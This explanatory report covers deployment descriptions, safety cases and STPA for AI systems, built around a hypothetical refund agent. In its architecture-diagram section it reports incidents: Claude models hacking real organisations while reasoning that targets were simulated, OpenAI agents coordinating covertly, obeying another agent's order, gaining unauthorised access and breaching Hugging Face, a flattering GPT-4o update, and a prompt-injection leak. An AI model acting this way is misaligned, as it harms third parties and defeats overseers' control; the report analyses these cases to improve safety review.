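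Only one question, about whether certain connections were encrypted, came close to asking for a risk. None of the connections were encrypted. The average score on this question rose from 0.83 to 1.33 out of 2, though the gain could be due to chance. The diagrams had no way to mark a missing feature, so an arrow without an encryption label could mean that the connection was unprotected or that nobody had checked. Schneider and colleagues consider this the hardest problem with such diagrams. In a deployment description, a developer can partly avoid this problem by writing "no encryption (checked)" instead of leaving the arrow unlabeled.

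The students also had to point to code that proved each answer, but the diagram did not help with this. They averaged 2.71 points out of 9 with it and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who used the links to the code for most questions scored about four times as high on this part as those who used them less. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the students chose whether to use the links and the researchers used the same links as their answer key.

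The experiment is good evidence that a diagram helps inexperienced people find facts about a system. The students had 1.1 years of work experience on average, so specialists might gain less. The students also answered set questions, so they didn't have to decide what to look for. With a similar diagram, a reviewer of the refund agent could probably answer "Which payment systems can the agent reach?" more accurately, but would still have to think of the question.

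### Tools that suggest uses and harms

Other researchers have built tools to help developers think of the questions. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes one for people writing instructions for a new AI application. In its example, a developer is building an English-to-French translator. A symbol warns the developer of possible risks, and clicking on it brings up related news articles and a list of possible uses and harms written by a language model. On another screen, the developer can explore the uses, the people they affect and the harms in more depth. A translator's risks are easier to see when somebody imagines a specific use, such as a patient relying on it to read the dose on a medicine bottle.

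*RiskLens* (2026) describes several related tools. AHA! uses language models to write examples of how a system's failures could hurt particular groups in a given deployment. ExploreGen generates possible uses and sorts them by the AI Act's risk categories. BLIP starts from online articles about the undesirable consequences of digital technologies, and Farsight combines incident reports with generated examples. Real incidents are more convincing than imagined ones, but they cover only harms already reported.

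*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes developers who see responsible-AI work ("RAI") as irrelevant to what they build, and proposes engaging them with memorable stories. Convincing examples may matter most for these developers. They can fill in a form by writing "not applicable" in every field, which is harder to do after reading a story about a similar product.

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) includes the instructions for a brainstorming tool built on the language model GPT-4.1. The model must name one specific risk in under ten words, with details of how the harm would occur. The instructions give "Creates bias in the system" as a bad answer and "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" as a good one. The second is much more useful to a reviewer because a tester can change the name on a resume and compare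 the scores.

However, the only product information in that instruction is the intended use. A language model given only the fact that a system ranks job applicants cannot determine whether the system receives their names. If the company removes names first, the suggestion is precise but wrong for that deployment. The developer has to check whether suggestions like these apply, and they are most useful alongside a description detailed enough to check them against.

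Counting suggestions would therefore be a poor way to judge such tools. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool suggests 40 harms. The reviewers have already thought of 30, and another eight cannot happen in this deployment, which leaves two that are both new and possible. Those two might be well worth the effort, but reporting "40 harms" would greatly overstate the benefit.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) comes closer to comparing vague and specific descriptions. In this classroom study, teams completed one of three prominent impact assessment forms for an imaginary product, either a general-purpose video chatbot or a video chatbot for first-round job interviews. The paper concludes that such forms could help people imagine and reduce harms.

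Even so, the study cannot isolate the effect of a detailed description, because the products also differed. An interviewing chatbot can keep someone from getting a job, so a team might find more harms in it because it is more dangerous. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give every team the same product and vary only how much detail they provide about it.

### Missing branches in a fault tree

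The strongest experimental reason to distrust a detailed description comes from a study of fault trees for a car that won't start. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, reprinted from 1978) reports that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out" of such a tree. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the figures.

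The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Other groups did the same with a tree that lacked three of the named branches. The researchers warned everybody that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

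People who noticed the gap should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The researchers could calculate how large that category should have become from the estimates that people who saw the full tree gave for each branch.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree | What "other" should have become | What people estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
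| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but they did a little better than that suggests. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned about 38 percentage points to the branches missing from the shorter one. Those who saw the shorter tree accounted for about 16 of those points, or 41%, while students with the same tree accounted for only 16% of what was missing. There were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still did not adjust fully. Hiring an expert reviewer therefore only partly solves the problem.

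In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. This may be the most worrying result for safety review, since it suggests that a developer who omits a hazard can make the whole system look safer. The omission can be serious even if the hazard affects few users, as with context C in the earlier three-context example.

Adding detail to existing branches had only small effects, but splitting a branch in two made that cause seem more important. A description of the refund agent with five entries on offensive language and one on payments might therefore lead a reviewer to focus on the wrong risk, even if every entry were accurate.

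Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the effect. People may fail to think of causes they aren't shown (availability), be unsure which causes belong under which heading (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The right remedy depends on the explanation. Listing hazards before opening the developer's document would help with availability, clearer headings would help with ambiguity, and a reminder that the developer wants approval might help with credibility.

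The participants were asked to estimate percentages rather than find missing causes, so a reviewer whose job is to look for gaps may do better. But experts can be overconfident in their own field even when they try to allow for uncertainty. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been independent and well calibrated, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. The engineers may have shared a mistaken assumption. That would make the result less surprising, but it would still be a warning to reviewers who rely on agreement among experts.

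### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, concluded in 2009 that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. The design flaws behind the fire were between 17 and 37 years old.

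BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, produced the first two phases of its safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The duct had its own entry in the list of hazards, H73. According to the inquiry's executive summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems never properly assessed H73 and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The MOD team later rated H73 "Tolerable".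 QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

In the car experiment, people could not see the missing branches, but here the branch was listed and numbered. Anyone who counted the open entries would have known the work was unfinished. The safety case also had gaps, such as not addressing the lack of a fire suppression system in that part of the aircraft. But more detail would probably have helped little, because the people responsible for checking had not read what they already had.

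The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. It concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. This is plausible, since H73 identified the right duct, but it assumes that the MOD would have acted on a proper assessment. The same duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, which the inquiry thought should have been a "wake up call". The MOD did not react to that rupture, so it might not have reacted to a better safety case either.

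### Paper safety

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) uses the term "paper safety" for a culture that produces safety documents at the expense of real safety. The speech lists twelve common faults in military safety cases, several of which involve too much detail. Consultants wrote at great length to justify their invoices. They gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors looked at the process more than the substance. The writers of the safety cases also failed to consult the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. At the Nimrod's base, very few people knew the safety case existed.

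Haddon-Cave is also wary of diagrams. He has seen drawings of safety arguments that were yards long, and he warns of "a false comfort in complexity". His warning is consistent with the Hamburg experiment, because the students used a different kind of diagram. Theirs showed the parts of a system, and they could check it against the code. A safety argument diagram may have a box containing the claim that the developer has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, and a reader who stops there will not see the complications in the hazard log. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whom Haddon-Cave cites, lists this among the classic traps for people who write safety cases.

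The problem goes beyond military aircraft. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector complained that auditors had followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one.

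Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the organisation responsible write them itself, and give front-line staff a major role. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases" so that authors would focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety. In a 2013 speech (the UK Judiciary's *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*), he said the government had accepted almost all of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. But the MOD rejected risk cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

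### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar complaint about safety cases in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. A safety case argues that a model is safe, and Greenblatt expects that having to make this argument would distort researchers' judgement. The company probably would not stop if the argument failed, so its staff would be under pressure to make the argument look good.

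Greenblatt prefers a risk report, which collects the evidence on both sides. It would include safety incidents, broken commitments, staff interviews, and risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Experts with no financial conflict of interest would review the report and check what the company removed from the public version.

Greenblatt himself raises the main argument against this, which concerns the burden of proof. If a company only has to report the evidence it has, a lack of evidence can look like permission to go ahead, and the company can choose not to look for any. A safety case puts the burden on the developer. Greenblatt agrees that it belongs there, but he expects a focus on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that pointing out a bad one would trigger strong action. He would still let companies include a safety case in the risk report, where others could criticise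 it. One reader replied that changing the document's name would not make its authors much more willing to write about extreme dangers.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that Greenblatt's complaint echoes an old debate in safety engineering about paper safety. The through-life safety case it argues for would already contain much of the evidence Greenblatt wants. The paper also says that some safety cases for frontier AI could have the problem he describes.

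The engineers are right about what a safety case should be, but Greenblatt is predicting what companies will do under pressure, and the Nimrod case supports that prediction. The rules required a safety case and the MOD had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, yet the safety case still confirmed what everybody already believed. The same people might not have done any better with a risk report, since QinetiQ could have approved that without reading it too.

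Changing the contents might help more than changing the name. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's first full risk report, which is 104 pages long. The commentator noticed that some risks were missing and proposed a section called "Risks Not Considered" that would give a reason for each omission. The section would include risks that other major AI companies cover in their safety plans or model cards. Readers would then see some of the missing risks, but not those that no company has thought of.

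### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, but that is informed opinion rather than accident data. Habli and colleagues favour the method but have no conclusive evidence that it works. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* cites 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft used a safety case in one standard diagram format, but wide use does not show that the method is effective. The Nimrod is a single failure, so it is equally weak evidence that safety cases do not work in general.

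Disasters are so rare that an effect would be hard to measure. Suppose an industry has had one disaster every five years on average, introduces safety cases, and then goes ten years without another. If disasters occur independently at a constant rate and the safety cases made no difference, the chance of this is:

e^(−10/5) ≈ 14%

It would take 15 years without a disaster to bring the chance down to 5%. By then the industry would probably have changed its equipment, training and rules as well, and nobody could be sure which change had helped.

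Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting the hazards that developers fix because of a safety case. They would need evidence that each fix worked, because just counting listed hazards would have made the Nimrod's safety case look productive.

### Which details help a reviewer?

None of these studies closely resembles the review of a frontier AI model. The Hamburg students spent about 35 minutes on questions with known answers, while the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case spent months on questions with no known answers. The causes of a car's failure to start are well understood, but nobody has a complete fault tree for a new AI model, so nobody can calculate how much a reviewer has missed.

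The studies still give some guidance on how to write a description. In the refund agent's description, the shop could cover the same subject in a way that suggests the work is complete or in a way that gives the reviewer something to check. (The details below are invented.)

| Suggests the work is complete | Gives the reviewer something to check |
|---|---|
| All payments go through the refund service. | The agent has 14 accounts. We checked 12, and do not know whether the two marketing accounts can issue vouchers. |
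| We identified 20 hazards and mitigated them all. | We closed 12 of 20 hazards, with a test result for each. Eight are open, including wrong advice about refunds. |
| Other risks: none identified. | We did not consider fraud by our own staff, because the trial team has no fraud specialist. |

The longer entries on the right are useful because they give a reviewer something to follow up. The reviewer can ask about the two marketing accounts, read the 12 test results, or bring in a fraud specialist. The entries on the left give the reviewer nothing to follow up, and 50 pages of similar text wouldn't change that.

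A blank row for "other risks" probably isn't enough to make a reviewer look for gaps, since the people in the car experiment had one and still overlooked most of what was missing. The reviewer could instead read a one-page summary of the deployment, write down every hazard that comes to mind, and only then open the developer's list. The reviewer would then ask the developer about any hazard that appears only on the reviewer's list. The Nimrod inquiry suggests asking the people who operate the system to make a list too, which for the refund agent would include the staff who handle angry customers.

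Developers have a reason to leave open hazards out of their descriptions, because admitting to eight looks worse than claiming to have none. If reviewers delay a developer that lists its open hazards and quickly approve a competitor that writes "none identified", the first developer will learn to write the same. Reviewers therefore have to question an empty list at least as hard as a long one.

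## Which risks cannot be read off an architecture diagram?

An architecture diagram shows a system's components and what passes between them. A reviewer with a complete and accurate diagram can still miss a serious risk, because the diagram doesn't show how the components behave, what the people around them want, how long each step takes, or how people adapt to the system.

The diagram of the refund agent has all of these gaps. The box marked "Agent" would look the same for a sceptical model and a gullible one. If the shop judged its supervisor on customer satisfaction, the supervisor would have a reason to let doubtful refunds pass, but the diagram would not show this. The arrow for the daily report looks the same as the arrow for a refund request, although a refund request takes effect at once. The customers appear as a fixed source of messages, although they can share what they learn with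 each other.

Google's reliability engineers describe similar limits in an article for USENIX, an association for computing professionals. They write that at Google's size, architecture diagrams become too complex to analyse and are almost always incomplete or out of date. An engineer can't tell from even a current diagram which component could cause a critical outage, or whether an interaction that is safe in one context is unsafe in another.

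Terren puts more weight on incentives. A social media recommender can hold people's attention as designed and still spread misinformation, because the platform puts attention first. Terren also points out that the AI Act gives the same risk classification to a multinational with audit procedures and a small HR platform that can barely oversee its off-the-shelf tool. The two companies could submit identical diagrams despite this difference in oversight.

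Cases from 2025 and 2026 show five kinds of risk that an architecture diagram leaves out: unforeseen model behaviour, interactions between working components, feedback from users, contact with other AI agents, and effects of scale.

### Model behaviour that nobody foresaw

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The written instructions said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) called this an escape, although the models used a connection that was already open.

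Anthropic is most concerned about the case involving Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it during the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that this would be a real and unacceptable attack if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

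Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also reported a fourth incident, which its first search had missed.

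Two other models faced similar tests. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns. A diagram of the test environment would not have shown these differences in behaviour, because it would have had the same box for all three models.

Anthropic's testing before release had never included an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted limits. The company has since built one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. These rates come from a simulation, so they may not hold on the real internet. But they show that a tester who thought of the right test could have found the behaviour.

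Outside testers have seen related behaviour. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

### Parts that each work as designed

Some accidents happen although nothing has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with anti-theft devices, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion set off the devices, and the cars blocked the exits until tow trucks arrived. Neither the devices nor the ferry had malfunctioned. According to USENIX's summary of the talk *STPA for Software Systems*, such interactions cause most of the software outages that engineers fail to anticipate.

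Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an AI calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, but the email reveals the appointment. All three tools worked, and moving the meeting was the right decision.

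Doshi and colleagues used software to search every possible sequence of steps, up to a set length, in a formal model of such an agent. Without rules on which data each tool may receive, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data by email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The result applies to a model of the agent rather than a running product, and it depends on somebody labelling the private data correctly.

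They also mention a real case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents. In both examples, a component diagram would have shown a path from the private data to an outside audience, but not that a calendar entry can be harmless when one person reads it and damaging when another does.

### Feedback between users and the system

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

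OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes reward an answer because it agrees with them, and training then makes such answers more common, which can earn them more approval. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

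OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for flattery, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. More trial users would probably not have helped, since their approval was part of the problem.

The review had also paid little attention to people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI wrote that people were doing this much more often than a year earlier, and that it had not been a primary focus. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

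### Contact with other AI agents

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing agents that it mostly meant to keep apart. In many environments, the agents had no internet access and no tool for messaging each other. They could install software from OpenAI's internal package service. The set-up relied on this service only supplying software.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the sequence of events:

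- On 12 May, an agent left a note on the package service asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a later outage did not know that agents had built a message board.
- On 4 July, heavy use by agents brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages.
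- By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and regained internet access.
- On 11 and 12 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test.
- On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

The agents behaved differently as a group. They divided up the work and offered each other help, and some stopped pursuing their own tasks. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as though someone had authorised it. Other agents saw the same message board and refused to take part. A reviewer who tested one agent alone could not have seen how it would respond to an order from another.

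OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work in teams. Difficult tasks also contributed. During the Hugging Face incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved.

The messaging also makes the test results less reliable. OpenAI ran the tests to learn what its models could do, but an agent that gets help from others may score higher than it would alone.

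### Effects of scale

A diagram of an agent is the same whether a company runs the agent once or a million times. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and in six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude had broken into real systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had a 4% chance of finding a break-in. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

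The rate depends on the tests as well as the models, since every incident occurred in tests that Irregular had built. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no further cases as serious. No human team could read that many transcripts, so the reviewer has to trust software to read them. But one type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

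Scale can also overload a component that works well for a few users, as the package service's outage showed. It can also spread a single fault to many people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, which had one default personality for all of them.

### How STPA looks for these risks

Nancy Leveson of MIT developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that inspecting components separately would miss. The method treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person or software, acts on a process and uses feedback to form a model of it. If that model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when it works as designed.

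Thomas (2024) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to switch off the descent engines on landing. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded, they vibrated. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, and the software switched off the engines about 40 metres up. The vibration was expected, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements.

*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) divides STPA into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI systems trained by trial and error, adds a fifth step, deriving safety requirements.

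### The refund agent, step by step

To define the purpose, the shop's reviewer lists the losses to prevent, which are money paid out on false claims and honest customers not getting the refunds they are owed. The reviewer then names the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses, such as the agent approving refunds for goods that arrived in good condition. The reviewer also decides where the system ends, and in this case includes the customers.

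Next, the reviewer models the control structure by asking who can influence what, and how they learn about the result.

| Controller | Action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Changes the agent's instructions; switches off refunds | Daily report |
| Agent | Requests a refund | Order record; the customer's account of what happened |
| Refund service | Pays or refuses | The day's running total |
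| Customers | Choose how to word a claim | A refund or a refusal; what other customers say worked |

The last row does not appear in the architecture diagram. Customers have no official control over the agent, but they can steer it, and each reply helps them learn how.

In the third step, the reviewer asks how each action could be unsafe. The USENIX article gives four possibilities.

| Type of unsafe action | Example |
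|---|---|
| Nobody takes a necessary action | The agent refuses a customer whose order never arrived |
| Somebody takes a wrong or inadequate action | The agent refunds a customer whose goods arrived intact |
| The action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The supervisor switches off refunds a day after a fraud begins |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The supervisor leaves refunds off after the fraud has ended |

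The fourth step is to work out why an unsafe action might happen. The controller may decide badly, or it may get wrong feedback or none. Its action may never reach the process it controls, or the process may respond wrongly. For the refund to a customer whose goods arrived intact, the obvious cause to check is the feedback. The order record shows that a parcel arrived but not what condition the contents were in, so the agent has only the customer's description to rely on.

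Suppose that in the first week 50 people make false claims and 10% succeed (these numbers are invented). The shop loses 5 × $50 = $250. One of them posts the successful wording on a forum. A few weeks later, 500 people a week are using it, and 60% succeed:

500 × 60% × $50 = $15,000 a week, or about $2,143 a day

The weekly loss has grown 60-fold without any change to the model, the tools or the limits. Legitimate refunds come to about $2,000 a day, so total refunds are about $4,143 a day, below the $5,000 cap. Each person claims once, for their own order, so the limit of one refund per order doesn't stop them either. The supervisor's daily report shows refunds have doubled, but a faulty batch of goods could explain that.

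The reviewer can now require the shop to have some evidence about the goods besides the customer's story. For instance, the shop could choose one in 20 damaged-goods refunds at random and ask those customers to send the goods back. That would catch about 15 of the 300 successful false claims each week and inconvenience at most about 23 honest customers. The supervisor would soon know that something was wrong, which they could not have learned from the cap.

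The Google engineers found the same weakness in their own systems. They had given a lot of attention to how software makes decisions and less to the information it receives. In 2021, a program that reduces unused computing quotas received a figure for one service's usage that was far too low. As designed, it scheduled a cut to the quota and waited several weeks before making it, so that someone could step in. But it sent no warning that the cut was pending, and a significant outage followed.

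STPA did not require the reviewer to list customers as controllers. Another analyst might have left them out and never found the forum scenario. The method gives analysts a systematic way to search for risks, but they can still draw the system boundary in the wrong place.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent inside a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they identified was the oversight team shutting down the agent too late, after it had produced something harmful. This can happen because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. A diagram could correctly show the warning, the team and the off switch without showing either delay.

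Another of the methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), examines how ordinary variation adds up. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to access rules and remove alerts that never catch anything, while reviewers get more code to check in the same number of hours. Each change would be reasonable on its own, but together they would weaken control of the agent. A model upgrade could have a similar effect overnight if the monitors were still tuned to the old model.

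Some of the problems were gaps in the published descriptions. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role with authority to expand a deployment but none with authority to scale it back. They caution that they have not confirmed whether any of these hazards occur in practice. FRAM also assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent trying to evade its monitors.

Doshi and colleagues applied an adapted version of STPA to their calendar agent. They began with what each person involved would value, such as privacy, and turned the loss of it into a requirement. They then turned the requirement into a rule that software outside the agent could enforce. The rule blocks event details from going to people who are not invited. The shop could do the same with its refund rules.

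*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool that helps people carry out safety analyses. The hazards included an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. The paper derived 29 principles from such hazards and linked each to a specific point in the tool's code. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) found that STPA could identify sources of harm in both how people develop an AI system and how they operate it.

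It is less clear how much better STPA is than the alternatives. Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, at a much lower cost. But Leveson created the method, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. Google's engineers report finding hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage, with each analysis taking a few weeks of engineering work. They do not say how many would have caused an outage if left alone.

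### Would a better description have helped?

Most of these cases involved at least one fact that somebody could have written down or checked beforehand, so they don't show that the worst risks are impossible to describe.

| Case | What a better description would have shown | What no description could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | The internet was open, and nobody had listed the permitted targets | Mythos 5 would explain away signs that its targets were real |
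| Calendar agent | Private event details could reach the email tool | Which details the agent would include in a given email |
| GPT-4o update | Users' ratings now shaped training, and no release test covered flattery | How strongly the changes would reinforce each other |
| OpenAI's agents | Separate agents shared a service with its own internet connection, and key monitors were off | The agents would cooperate, and would find unknown security flaws |

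An accident usually requires several conditions at once, so a description that reveals any one of them can help prevent it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

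Even the models' behaviour depended partly on details that belong in a deployment description. OpenAI found in its test that running a model with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. A reviewer who knew that the tests ran without either would have had a reason to ask for stronger isolation.

On this evidence, a better description could have helped prevent most of the failures. One reason to be careful with that conclusion is hindsight. A reviewer in April 2026 would have seen the package service among many other shared components and might have accepted "supplies software" as a full account of it. OpenAI had tested and validated its isolated environments, and its engineers would probably have described them as secure.

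Second, companies can publish only the incidents they have noticed and understood. A failure that nobody could have described in advance may also be harder to recognise afterwards, so published cases probably make such failures look rarer than they are.

Carlucci and colleagues point to risks that fall between the two columns of the table. A detailed description can show whether a control exists and who is responsible for it, but not whether reviewers are still careful after six months or whether exceptions have piled up. Those facts do not exist when the developer writes the description, but they are easy enough to measure once the system is running.

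The developer can limit the damage even from behaviour that nobody can foresee. The shop's $5,000 daily cap does this for refunds, provided that the agent can't change the refund service. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package service they were only supposed to download from. With a model that capable, a reviewer has to ask what would happen if the agent attacked the cap.

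## What keeps a description true once the system is running?

A deployment description can be correct on the day of the review and wrong a few months later. Engineers working on automated vehicles have developed ways to measure whether a safety claim still holds, and medical device regulators have started to approve some future changes in advance. Both methods work only if someone has written down the assumptions behind the safety argument.

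### How a correct description goes out of date

A model update is the most obvious change that can make a description false. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not notice the update. In MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, participants were unsure how to handle changes to an underlying model that the product's maker cannot clearly see. A description can also become false when somebody connects a new tool, as the shop's marketing team did with vouchers.

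A new group of users or patients can change the risk even if the software stays the same. Octopath, the Airlock product that counts dividing cells, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied noticeably from week to week. The MHRA attributes the variation to changes in the patient population.

A supervisor's growing trust in the system is harder to see. If the refund agent makes a mistake in 1% of conversations, a supervisor who reads 50 a day will find one about every two days. If an update cuts the rate to 0.1%, the supervisor will find one about every 20 working days and may start to skim, but the description will still list 50 conversations read a day. According to the MHRA, participants in another Airlock workshop called this a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking a tool's notes because the notes have been accurate.

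Incident reports tend to miss a slow decline in a system's performance. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring medical AI, points out that gradual degradation does not count as a reportable event, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. Suppose a tool found 97 of every 100 cancers last year and finds 90 this year. It now misses ten in every 100 instead of three, but last year's tool could also have missed any one of those ten, so a report of a single miss would not show the decline.

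### Indicators tied to safety claims

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, recommends safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who helped write the standard, has done much to explain them. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. An ordinary performance measure, such as passenger comfort, can get worse without contradicting the safety case.

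The safety case for the road-sign reader might claim that the reader misreads at most 1 in 1,000 signs and that cars spend at most 0.1% of their time in fog. The car maker could check both figures within weeks. Judging safety by counting deaths would take far too long, because American roads see roughly one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives 10 million miles a year would have about one death a decade.

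*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes building such measurements into a safety case that changes as data arrive. Engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, monitor those points during operation, analyse what the data mean for the claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to advanced models. It proposes software that links claims to indicators and flags the claims that a change affects.

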